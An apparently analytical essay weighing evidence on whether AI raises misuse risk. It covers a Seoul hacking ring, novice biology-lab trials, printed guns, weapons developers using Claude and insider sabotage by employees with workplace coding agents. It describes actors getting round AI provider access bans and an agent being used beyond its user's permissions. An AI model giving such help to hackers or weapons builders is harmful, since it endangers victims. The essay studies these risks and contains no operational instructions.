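The Seoul case gives the clearest figures on amplification. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that in October 2026 police announced they suspected seven people of stealing 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, including hospitals and private academies. They were the first suspects South Korean police had caught in a large hacking operation that used generative AI.

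Two articles report that the alleged leader carried out mock attacks for a security company from 2019 to 2022. That is more relevant training than most IT degrees provide, and it would have qualified him for the trial by Yu and colleagues. Yet one of the articles, *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미* (박, 2026, ZDNet Korea), introduces him as someone without an IT degree and treats the case as proof that anybody can now hack with AI. The other, *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026), reports that the 32-year-old had studied arts and sport and told police he learned hacking from YouTube and blogs.

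For most of a year, he broke into companies without much help from AI. From late August 2026, he used a coding agent and a freely available program that runs intrusion tests by itself. Police attribute 60 of his roughly 90 break-ins to the 44 days from 31 August to 13 October, which leaves about 30 for the preceding year. His rate therefore rose about 17-fold, from roughly one break-in every 12 days to more than one a day.

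The exact figure isn't reliable. The 30 comes from subtracting 60 from a rounded total, and only 15 victims had come forward, so police may have missed some of the earlier ones. The leader may have used AI a little before he began using it heavily. By then he also had a year of practice, and he became less selective about his targets, so the later ones may have been easier to break into. There is no comparison group to separate the effect of AI from these other causes.

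But undercounting alone can't explain so large an increase. Even if police had missed half of the earlier break-ins, the rate would still have risen about eightfold. The rate also rose while police were arresting his alleged accomplices, so extra help is unlikely to explain it. AI very probably made him much faster, though nobody can say by how much. In terms of volume uplift, there was still one attacker, but he carried out more successful attacks.

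박 quotes Seoul police as concluding that AI is lowering the barrier to entry into cybercrime. Their case is poor evidence for that, because the same man had already entered cybercrime. According to 何, the police also said that attacks on this scale used to take a whole hacking organisation, and the case supports that claim better.

The gang broke in faster but made little money. It demanded 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 organisations, and only one paid, sending 300,000 won, or a little over $200. The bottleneck was getting paid, as Hughes and colleagues would expect. But the gang had still stolen people's records, including some children's.

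### Why the forums and Anthropic can both be right

Hughes and colleagues find that AI has done little to help beginners get into cybercrime, and they advise policymakers not to panic. Anthropic describes lone individuals doing the work of state-backed teams. The two disagree about how far AI has lowered the barrier to entry, but most of their observations are compatible.

One reason is that the forum researchers wanted to know what usually happens, while Anthropic's investigators look for the worst cases. Suppose one AI-related thread in 20,000 described a beginner who had built something dangerous with AI. The full collection would then contain about nine such threads, and someone who read 23,000 threads at random would have roughly a 30% chance of finding none. A company that searches its own records for such users could find several and report on them. Successes that rare would barely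 change the ordinary cybercrime trade, but a few of them could do serious damage.

Both groups' findings may also be skewed by their incentives or sources. Hughes and colleagues point out that companies in this field benefit from presenting small experiments as a major trend, and that outsiders usually can't check the data. Anthropic's reports make the company look vigilant, although they also publicize that criminals find its product useful. The forum researchers depend on people who talk in public, but the lone activist, the students and the Seoul gang's leader could all have acted without posting about it.

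The two kinds of evidence also agree more closely if we allow for levels of ability between "skilled" and "unskilled". Apart from the ransomware seller and the North Korean workers, nearly everyone in these cases whose background is known had some relevant ability. The Seoul leader had tested companies' defences for a living, one of the students had worked at a security firm, and the Japanese boy had spent years teaching himself. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, too, people who already knew the job used AI to reach systems that most of their counterparts couldn't. AI seems to make the most difference to people with intermediate skills, who know enough to direct it and notice its mistakes but couldn't previously have carried out a large attack alone.

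Premise 2 is therefore partly right for malicious software. AI has probably increased the number of people who can carry out a serious attack, but most of the known newcomers already had some of the skill. People with partial skill far outnumber experts, so the increase could be large. But they are a small minority of a typical workforce, and many of them work in its IT department. There is still little evidence that AI has turned someone like the clerk with the booking app into a dangerous attacker.

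That could change, because someone can package an expert's way of using AI for other people. Before 2026, Hughes and colleagues found no serious attack tools for sale with AI built in, so a beginner had to choose between a ready-made script and an AI system that needed skilled direction. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that free, public software reproduced much of what the spying group had built around Claude in 2025. The Seoul leader used one such program, and Korean media linked the same program to attacks on several banks. Unlike the old virus kits, these programs can adapt to each target.

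## Biology and physical devices: from a design to a working thing

A hacking tool is finished once somebody has written it, because a program that runs on one computer will usually run on others. Somebody with a plan for a pathogen or a weapon still has to make it, and it may fail for reasons that aren't in the plan. Good answers from an AI system are therefore weak evidence for premise 2 when the hazard is physical. Better evidence would be cases where untrained people used AI to make something that worked.

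### Nine successes among 153 beginners

Hong and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind. The novices had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. Staff taught everyone safety and how to use a chatbot, but nothing about the tasks or the equipment. The AI models ran without safety filters, so refusals probably don't explain the results.

The novices tried five tasks. Three of them (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a low-risk virus) stand for the main stages of making a virus from scratch. The researchers had decided beforehand to judge the trial by how many people passed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates:

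| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a low-risk virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI passed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this good for the AI group about 76% of the time (P = 0.759). With one more success in the AI group and one fewer in the other, the AI group would have had the higher success rate. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

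Nine successes are still enough to rule out a very large effect. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions collected before the results came out from 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median guess was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. If everyone in the AI group had had a 27% chance, about 21 of them would have succeeded, and the probability of 4 or fewer successes would have been about one in a million. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% without AI and 40% with it, perhaps because the work has become easy for them.

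The AI probably did help a little. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but that is weak evidence by itself, since it would happen about one time in five if AI made no difference and the tasks were independent. A larger share of the AI group also completed each of 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. But someone who gives up early is missing from every later step, so these aren't 22 separate pieces of evidence. The most convincing difference is in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with about an 86% probability that it helped at all.

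The same few people also seem to have succeeded at all three tasks. Participants could try to produce the virus only after they had grown cells successfully, so anyone who passed the two harder tasks had passed all three. If success at the two harder tasks were unrelated, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have passed both. In fact, 5% and 7% did. Some beginners probably pick up laboratory work quickly, and in this trial they passed all three tasks about as often without AI as with it.

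### Beginners who outscored experts on a screen

A study of computer-based work from the same month had a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten of the participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and the rest had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. People with AI did better than people with only the internet on seven of the eight sets.

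The study reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for each wrong one. That number rose from one right answer for every 19 wrong ones to one for about every five. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times, from about 5% to a little over 17%. The effect is large and very unlikely to be due to chance, but the novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

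The questions were hard for experts too. Novices with AI outscored them on three of the four sets that the experts took, including virology (28% to 22%) and human pathogens (41% to 31%). The experts did better on molecular biology (33% to 25%). They had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The result is a good reason to think that a novice with AI can look up or work out things that used to require training, but it doesn't show that the novice is as capable as a working virologist.

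AI models working alone often did better than novices using AI. On molecular biology, for example, the models scored 49%, nearly twice the novices' score. Some novices must have asked poor questions or rejected good answers.

The 2024 studies of written work had found much less. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes an OpenAI test in which 100 people answered questions about creating biological threats. GPT-4 gave them at most a mild advantage over the internet, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. In an exercise by the research organisation RAND, teams with AI produced attack plans no more workable than those of teams without it. The models in both studies are several generations old, so the results are mainly useful as a baseline. After comparing them with the 2026 trials, the review suggests that AI may help much more with digital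 analysis than with physical laboratory work.

### Skilled hands and wrong answers

Part of the reason is that the task in Zhang's study ended with an answer, while the task in Hong's required more work after that. Test questions are also tidier than laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that everyday experiments involve failures, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Tests based on pictures chosen for scientific papers may miss these problems.

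The usual explanation for the rest of the gap is tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera includes muscle memory and sense memory in this category and argues that people learn them from hands-on mentors. Judging by eye whether cells look healthy is one example. Both groups in Hong's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because videos can show hand movements. Between the second week and the last, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

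Romero-Severson and colleagues saw the same difficulty at Los Alamos. While designing their trial, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The version they finally used didn't have this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

In that trial of ten people, 3 of the 5 with AI finished the task on their first attempt, compared with 1 of the 5 without. With so few people, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the reported totals were 4 with AI and 3 without, although the description of the separate attempts adds up to only 2 for the group without AI. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the totals don't show what beginners could do alone. The results are consistent with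 AI giving a useful amount of help or none.

History gives some support to the idea that tacit knowledge is a barrier to building biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and a biologist with graduate training, yet its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s are not known to have hurt anyone. Cruder attacks need less skill. In 1984, members of a commune in Oregon, whose laboratory was run by a nurse, made 751 people ill by contaminating food in local restaurants. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has already partly lowered the barrier, and the popularity of YouTube in Hong's trial suggests that they are right.

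But a shortage of tacit knowledge can't fully explain why the novices failed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's chats and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set, which can be done entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people who reached this step as choosing correctly, but many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. By their last attempt, 27 of the 60 were using the wrong pieces and another 4 had the wrong method, so these 31 would have failed however skilled they were at lab work. Of the remaining 29, 12 succeeded.

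That is a success rate of 41% for the hands-on part, compared with 21% if all 56 had really chosen correctly. If all 60 had got the right pieces and method and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have passed instead of 12. That is nearly a third of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, wrong answers from the AI probably explain a good part of the disappointing result on this task.

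How people used the AI is less likely to explain their failures. In Hong's trial, people who used it more or sent it more pictures were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. A bigger problem may be that beginners can't tell which answers to trust. In Zhang's study, when people with AI said they were completely sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. A wrong answer in a laboratory could waste several days and some of the materials, whereas in the study it only lost them a mark.

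### Whether newer models would do better

Both trials used models from mid-2025, which is a serious objection to relying on Hong's result, particularly since Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants. The newer models also cope better with badly written questions, which beginners are likely to ask. The 2026 review cites work showing that current models can accurately guide someone through making a live virus from commercially produced DNA. Accurate guidance removes one of the main reasons beginners failed in 2025, though it doesn't guarantee that a beginner would succeed.

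Other evidence suggests that newer models still have trouble with laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records and asked AI agents to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They understood earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one. The criteria came from what the laboratory had decided, so a sensible alternative could have scored badly. When given a one-sentence hint, the agents often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A trained biologist could give such a hint, but most beginners wouldn't know what to say.

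After learning the results of Hong's trial, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted a 7% success rate with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. Their original forecasts had been much too high, and the new ones look like an overcorrection. If the models now give good advice on the DNA task, the success rate in a repeat could easily exceed 7%. As of November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described larger uplift as something future trials might show. METR would like a new trial every six months. Hong's trial cost $1.9 million, which seems cheap for evidence on a question this important.

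A better model may also be harder to use for harm. In Zhang's study, about 90% of people with AI gave no sign that the models' safeguards had hindered them. Anthropic has since put much stronger limits on biology questions in its most capable models. Open-weight models can have safeguards too. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's open-weight model refused or steered away from about 89% of harmful requests in tests, averaged across several kinds of harm. But if someone keeps making harmful requests to a downloaded copy, no company can stop them by closing their account.

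Even a large gain in laboratory success wouldn't increase the danger proportionally. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which AI made success five times as likely. The median estimate of the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak (at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage) in 2028, by accident or on purpose, rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. These are guesses, but a less than fivefold rise makes sense because the estimate also covers accidents and attackers who already have the skill.

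### Help for people who already know biology

Critics also say the novice trials study the wrong people, because someone with a biology degree starts much closer to being able to do harm, so a little help could be enough. The 2026 review makes a similar point about people with basic university training, who can ask more precise questions than a novice and judge the answers better.

Hong's trial doesn't support this, but it could hardly have done so, because it admitted only novices, whose experience differed only slightly. Half of the participants came from biological subjects, and those with more experience of biology didn't benefit noticeably more from AI at growing cells. METR expects trials with experts to be substantially harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

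There is some evidence that AI can help skilled people. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 found changes that made a standard laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. That gain was on one procedure and doesn't make a whole project 79 times faster. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Trained scientists may therefore run into some of the same limits as the novices.

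GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI affects both newcomers and experts. Specialised AI models for designing biological molecules used to require programming skill, but a coding agent can now do some of this work, so more people could use them. Experts can use agents to test far more designs than before. The first effect might create new entrants if they could also make what they had designed, while the second amplifies what experts can already do. In Zhang's study, people with AI scored 78% on one coding task and people without it scored 17%, so the software seems to have become easier to use.

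The known cases of worrying use involve trained people. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes five biology cases, and everyone in them was a working scientist. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm, and it withheld their names and countries. Most of the work had links to state-backed research, and some of it could have helped develop treatments but also made dangerous viruses more dangerous. The scientists had bypassed Anthropic's ban on access from their countries.

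In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with older Claude models, and Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical. In another, a newer model drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. The scientists could already do this sort of research, so AI at most made them faster. Anthropic doesn't treat the cases as evidence that AI-assisted biological attacks are imminent.

The cases are poor evidence that beginners aren't trying. Anthropic designed its filters mainly to stop novices from recreating known weapons, so a novice may get a refusal and leave. When Anthropic checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, mostly ordinary civilian science. A search like that probably wouldn't find a lone beginner.

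If help for experts is the greater danger, the worry about AI and biology could be well founded even though premise 2 is mostly false. Evidence from 2025 suggests that AI gave untrained people a lot of knowledge but only a little more success in the laboratory. Nobody knows how much the models of late 2026 improve laboratory success, though the effect is probably larger than it was in 2025.

### What a drawing leaves to the builder

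The evidence on devices is more limited. There seems to be no trial like Hong's in which beginners try to build a machine with and without AI, so the best anyone can do is ask which parts of the job the AI takes over.

Suppose an office manager wants a bracket to hold a heavy screen on a wall. He describes it to an AI tool, gets a 3D model and prints it in plastic. The bracket fits and holds the screen at first, but plastic slowly stretches under a constant load, so it may fail three months later, when someone is sitting underneath. An engineer would have asked what the bracket was made of and how long it had to last. The AI may ask too, and it can do the calculation if it has the load and the material, but it can't detect a weak layer left by the printer.

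As with the clerk's booking app, the maker's own test doesn't reveal the danger. The bracket can hurt only the people near it, though.

AI can do much of the design work for a weapon, such as calculating sizes, suggesting materials and simulating how parts will behave. The builder still needs the materials, which range from plastic anyone can buy to explosives the law tightly controls. Access to machines also varies. A desktop printer costs a few hundred dollars, but precise metalwork needs better equipment and someone who knows how to use it.

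Testing is often the hardest step to avoid. Each test of a physical weapon uses up parts and may make noise that neighbours report. It can also injure the builder, often the first victim of a badly made explosive. An AI system can warn about such dangers, but its user must recognise when the real object no longer matches the description.

### Printed guns since 2013

Printed firearms are a useful comparison because the designs have been public for more than a decade. In May 2013, Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, posted the files for a mostly plastic, single-shot pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days before the US State Department told him to remove them, and copies kept circulating.

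Tens of thousands of people downloaded the files that week, but there is no sign that more than a tiny fraction of them built a working gun. The design was not the only obstacle. Wilson had used a second-hand industrial printer that cost about $8,000. The pistol was also a bad weapon, and when the US firearms agency tested copies, at least one burst. In most of the United States, people could buy a much better gun in a shop.

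Yoshitomo Imura, one of the first people to go to prison over printed guns, received a two-year sentence in Japan in 2014. He worked at an institute of technology and had designed guns of his own, so he was not a beginner. The man who attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, in 2019 had dropped out of a chemistry degree. He carried several homemade guns, some with printed parts, and killed two people. His weapons jammed repeatedly, which probably saved lives.

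Later designs worked better. Hobbyists tested one another's guns, corrected the files and wrote clearer instructions, while printers became cheap. In 2020 a German designer released a semi-automatic gun that people could build without buying regulated gun parts, and resistance fighters in Myanmar made copies of it after the 2021 coup. In December 2024, police in the United States arrested a man for killing a health insurance executive in New York and said he had a partly printed pistol. His two computer science degrees suggest general technical ability but not gunsmith training. Police in several countries have also arrested teenagers with printed guns.

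These are only the cases that reached the news, so they can't show what share of builders had relevant skills. They do suggest that the early builders were mostly enthusiasts, while later ones included people with no obvious background in making weapons. So the files did eventually help bring in new builders, but this took about seven years of other people's testing and much cheaper machines.

Printed guns also have substitutes. Strict laws made it hard to buy a gun in Japan, but in 2022 a veteran of the country's navy killed Shinzo Abe, the former prime minister, with a homemade gun of metal pipes and tape that had no printed parts.

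AI seems unlikely to change this hazard much. A builder can already find a free design that many people have tested, while a new design from an AI system would be as unproven as Wilson's pistol was in 2013. AI would be more useful for troubleshooting failed prints. It might make a bigger difference to devices with no tested public design, but without hobbyists to find the faults, the builder would have to do all the testing.

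### Weapons developers who used Claude

The six weapons cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involve much more ambitious devices, and none of the people in them look like beginners. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In two of the six, people used Claude to gather intelligence or buy goods. In the other four, they used it to develop software for weapons, and Anthropic found that they already had expertise in the hardware and access to it.

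Anthropic linked one of the Chinese developers to a defence manufacturer and another to military research institutions. The Russian developers, who were working on armed drones, appeared to be a small team of specialist freelancers with ties to a university. The group in Yemen was running three missile and rocket programmes at once.

Like the biology cases, these cases can't show how many beginners asked for help, since someone making a crude weapon at home would be less likely to appear on Anthropic's list. They are better evidence of what AI contributes to a team that has most of what it needs. The Yemeni group used Claude in place of human software engineers, assigning separate copies to write code, do research and check the code. If the group couldn't have hired engineers, AI may be what let it attempt a guided weapon. This resembles hacking, where people with some of the necessary skills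 seem to gain the most.

Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a weapon ready for use. The group test-fired a guided rocket, but the test appears to have failed. Within hours, its members were back asking Claude what had gone wrong. They had also built simulation software that ran without Claude, so they could try some fixes on a computer, but they would need another rocket to find out whether the fixes worked.

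## What an employer's AI access adds to what anyone can buy

Premise 3 is that a roll-out gives the tools to people who would not otherwise have them. That is true only if a company account reaches employees who would never have signed up for a coding agent at home, or lets employees do things that a private account doesn't.

### How many employees build with AI at work

In the second quarter of 2026, 52% of American employees used AI in their jobs, according to a Gallup survey reported in Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026). Of these users, 16% used it for help with coding, which is about 8% of all employees. Software developers make up only 1% to 2% of American workers, so most of that 8% must have other jobs. But "coding assistance" could mean anything from a spreadsheet formula to a complete app, and many engineers, scientists and analysts wrote code before AI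 tools could do it for them. The survey doesn't show how many of the 8% resemble the clerk with the booking app.

OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that more than 5 million people use Codex, the company's coding agent, each week. About 20% of them, or roughly a million people, are "knowledge workers" rather than developers, and they mainly use it to produce work such as reports and spreadsheets. OpenAI also reports that the number of non-developers using Codex has grown 189-fold on company accounts and 137-fold on personal accounts since August 2025, so both groups must have been very small at the start.

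The growth figures also miss some of the most relevant people. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026), OpenAI's study of Codex use, used an automated system to sort users by what they mostly asked for rather than by occupation. A nurse who mostly used Codex to build apps would therefore count as a developer.

In the same study, among people who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous four weeks, 17.3% of those with company accounts had used Codex, compared with fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts. Technical staff still used it far more than others. At firms with good data on job titles, Codex produced 26.8% of the average engineer's AI output and 1.9% of the average legal employee's.

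Employers have also started to rely on what their staff build. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 with 1,719 responses from 97 countries. In it, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The builders may have been the firms' own programmers, though, and Malo and colleagues note that the survey doesn't show whether the tools are reliable.

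### Why a roll-out might add very little

The main objection to premise 3 is that the public can get the same tools cheaply or for free. Codex, for example, is available on free personal plans. Johnston and colleagues estimate that in May 2026, about 26% of Codex users on personal accounts made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more, up from about 2% in December 2025. An AI system estimated these times, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

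Many employees also use their private AI accounts at work, so an employer that refuses to buy AI for its staff will still have staff who use it. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study by the American telecoms company, found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier. Of all those who used AI on these devices, 67% did so through non-company accounts. Verizon's press release for the report, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), wrongly applies the 45% to unapproved use, or "shadow AI", when the report's figure includes approved use. The data end in November 2025, so current use is probably higher.

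The objection is strongest for deliberate harm, because someone who wants to attack a company has a reason to get a coding agent on their own. The gap between 17.3% and less than 1% describes people with no particular reason to want one. If those rates applied to the ten people with a harmful motive in the earlier hypothetical company, a roll-out would raise the number with a coding agent from less than 0.1 to 1.7, but most of the ten might already have one.

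The roll-out does reach new people who could cause harm by accident, because people who cause accidents don't go looking for the means to do it. The clerk might never have signed up for an app builder if it hadn't appeared in the office software she already used.

The comparison between accounts exaggerates this effect. People with personal accounts include students and people who want recipes, while some companies will have bought accounts specifically for their programmers, so giving everyone with a personal account a company account wouldn't make them seventeen times as likely to use a coding agent.

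### The same clerk with two accounts

A fairer comparison uses the same person in both cases. Suppose the clerk already has her own subscription to a coding agent, and her employer then gives her an account with the same agent.

Cost probably matters least. A company account saves an employee the price of a subscription and the trouble of choosing one, which will tempt some people who were only mildly curious. It won't make much difference to anyone determined enough to pay.

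Encouragement seems to matter more, and the best evidence comes from OpenAI. In January 2026, the company's legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex, even though their employer made it. By early April it produced about 20% of their AI output, and within another month about 75%. The increase coincided with an internal campaign that included training sessions. The staff's jobs had not changed, so the increase can't come from comparing different sorts of people, as a difference between personal and company accounts might. However, Codex was improving over those months, and few employers are as keen on AI as OpenAI. Gallup found in May 2026 that only 36% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI strongly agreed that their manager supported their team's use of it.

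Training can raise the risk by producing more builders, but it can also lower it by teaching them what to check. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users used "skills", which are shareable instructions for complicated jobs. A skill for setting up logins can give a clerk the benefit of a security specialist's knowledge, but if a careless colleague wrote it, the same mistake may end up in many apps.

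Connecting the tool to the company's data and systems probably increases risk the most. The Next Web reports that when OpenAI expanded Codex for office workers in 2026, it added plugins for 62 business applications, including Salesforce, which many firms use to store customer records. The same update let users create and share web apps that OpenAI hosts. At home, the clerk can build a booking app and fill it with invented names. To use real ones, she has to copy them out of the company's systems, which takes effort and may make her wonder whether she is allowed to. At work, the agent may be able to fetch the staff directory and the visitor list for her, and her mistake in the access rules would then expose real people's information instead of invented names.

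The connection can be dangerous even if it gives her no new access. She may already have permission to look up any visitor, one at a time, and have no reason to worry about it. But an app that copies the whole list creates a file that strangers could download.

Colleagues are also more likely to trust an app they open with their work login. If the clerk sent them a link to an app she had made at home, some would hesitate to enter a customer's phone number. This trust may extend to management, since a third of respondents to the McKinsey survey reported that their organisation had chosen to build instead of buy. A software vendor usually employs people to fix faults after a sale. If the firm builds the tool itself, someone there has to fix them, and the clerk may not know that she is responsible.

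Logging mostly lowers the risk, because an employer can usually arrange to see which apps exist on company accounts and who made them, and may be able to see what people asked for. It generally can't see this on private accounts, and private use also sends company information to outside firms without the company's agreement. Verizon's full report, the *2026 DBIR* (2026), lists shadow AI (the use of AI tools without the employer's approval) as the third most common type of accidental or careless data-handling violation by employees in its monitoring data. Shadow AI's share of those violations had quadrupled in a year. Employees submitted source code most often, and 3.2% of the violations involved research or technical documents.

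A company account only helps with this if people switch to it. The share of workplace AI users on outside accounts fell only from 72% to 67% in a year, so many evidently hadn't switched. An employee who plans something illegal also has good reason to stay on a private account or run an open-weight model at home.

### Who sabotages an employer

Employees already have access to their company's systems, so they can do damage that outside attackers have to work hard to do. If AI gives ordinary employees the skills of the IT department, an angry accountant might become as dangerous as an angry system administrator. Records of past sabotage give some idea of whether administrators were more dangerous because of their skills.

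*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005), a joint project of the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University's CERT computer security centre, examined 49 cases of sabotage between 1996 and 2002. In each case, a current or former employee or contractor deliberately damaged an American organisation's computer systems or data, or used them to harm a particular person. All the organisations were in sectors the government regards as critical, such as banking, telecommunications and food.

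Of these insiders, 86% held technical jobs. System administrators made up 38% and programmers 21%. The sample exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because 63% of the cases happened in information and telecommunications, where many staff are technical. But even if half of all employees at these organisations had held technical jobs, the technical half would have been about six times as likely to commit sabotage as the rest. The cases came from news reports, court records and Secret Service files, so the study will have missed sabotage that employers kept quiet, perhaps including the less damaging kind that an employee without technical skills could manage.

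Skill doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because 61% of the insiders used only fairly simple methods, such as ordinary commands. One city employee who had lost out on a promotion, for example, deleted files from his own and a colleague's computers the day before the new finance director started. Most of the insiders had been given privileged access when they were hired, with 57% receiving administrator rights and another 33% receiving some other kind. More than half no longer had authorised access by the time they attacked, but some got in through old accounts their employers had forgotten to shut off, and others used a colleague's password or an account they had secretly created.

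A more recent case involved both access and skill. Davis Lu had been a software developer at an Ohio company since 2007. The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025), citing a local news report, identifies the company as Eaton, which makes power equipment. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Lu began sabotaging the company's systems after a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and access. His code crashed servers and deleted colleagues' profiles. He also built a "kill switch" to lock everyone out if the company removed him from its staff directory, and the switch activated in September 2019. In the department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, an official put the losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars and said Lu had used "his access and technical knowledge". Lu was sentenced to four years in prison.

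A coding agent could now supply much of the technical knowledge, but not access to the company's servers. An accountant with similar code would normally have no permission to install it there, and wouldn't know the servers as well as someone who had worked on them for more than a decade.

Verizon's figures are limited evidence about who commits sabotage, because they count data breaches, and it takes no technical skill to email a customer list to yourself. Among 89 breaches in which someone inside the organisation had misused their access, 54% involved ordinary users rather than developers, administrators or managers. The most common motive was convenience, at 60%, as when somebody sends files to a personal account to work from home. Only 4% of misuse breaches involved a grudge, whereas 84% of the saboteurs in the 2005 study wanted revenge, at least in part. Misuse accounted for just under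 4% of all breaches, compared with nearly 9% for employees' mistakes.

None of these sources measures whether AI has weakened the link between technical jobs and sabotage. The cases in the 2005 study ended twenty years before ChatGPT came out, Lu was caught before AI could write useful code, and Verizon's breakdown of misuse covers people's jobs and motives but not whether AI helped them. A repeat of the 2005 study with cases from 2025 onwards could measure this if it also accounted for how many employees now have technical jobs.

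Until someone does that, the best guess is that AI will weaken the link a little. It could help people whose main obstacle was skill, but most of the known saboteurs didn't need much skill. AI would matter more if the company's agent had wider access than the employee using it, because she could then get the agent to do things she has no permission to do herself.

Anger may also make the roll-out matter more than the objection suggests. A particular event at work, most often a dismissal, triggered 92% of the attacks in the 2005 study, and 85% of the insiders had not considered how serious the consequences could be. Somebody in that state might use an agent already open at work but never install one at home. But 62% had made plans beforehand, so they would have had time to find a private tool. In 37% of cases, other people could have noticed the planning, usually from online activity, so an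 employer might have detected some of these plans from a company account's logs.

### Three workplaces

Marketing staff publish material as part of their job and often work with customer lists. A private subscription already lets them build a campaign website. A company account adds access to real customer records, so a mistake could expose thousands of people's data. Most use will be more routine. Johnston and colleagues found that sales and marketing staff at outside companies used Codex heavily for documents.

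Deliberate harm in such an office seems limited, but one of the 49 cases suggests how a roll-out might affect it. A company noticed that its graphic artist was good with computers and asked him to create its website. A few months later it told him that it planned to suspend him for absenteeism, and later that day he logged in remotely, deleted information from the site and added his own text and images. He already had the aptitude, but he got his access because the company had asked him to build the site. Companies that ask their marketing staff to build and run apps will put more people in that position. They can usually restore a defaced website, though, and an employee who wants to steal the customer list can do it without AI.

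A hospital has more to lose from the same mistakes. Insiders played a part in 19% of the healthcare breaches Verizon examined, compared with 12% of breaches overall, and staff errors have been among the main causes of healthcare breaches since Verizon began tracking them. These figures aren't specific to AI, and Verizon warns that reporting rules differ between industries, which could explain some of the gap.

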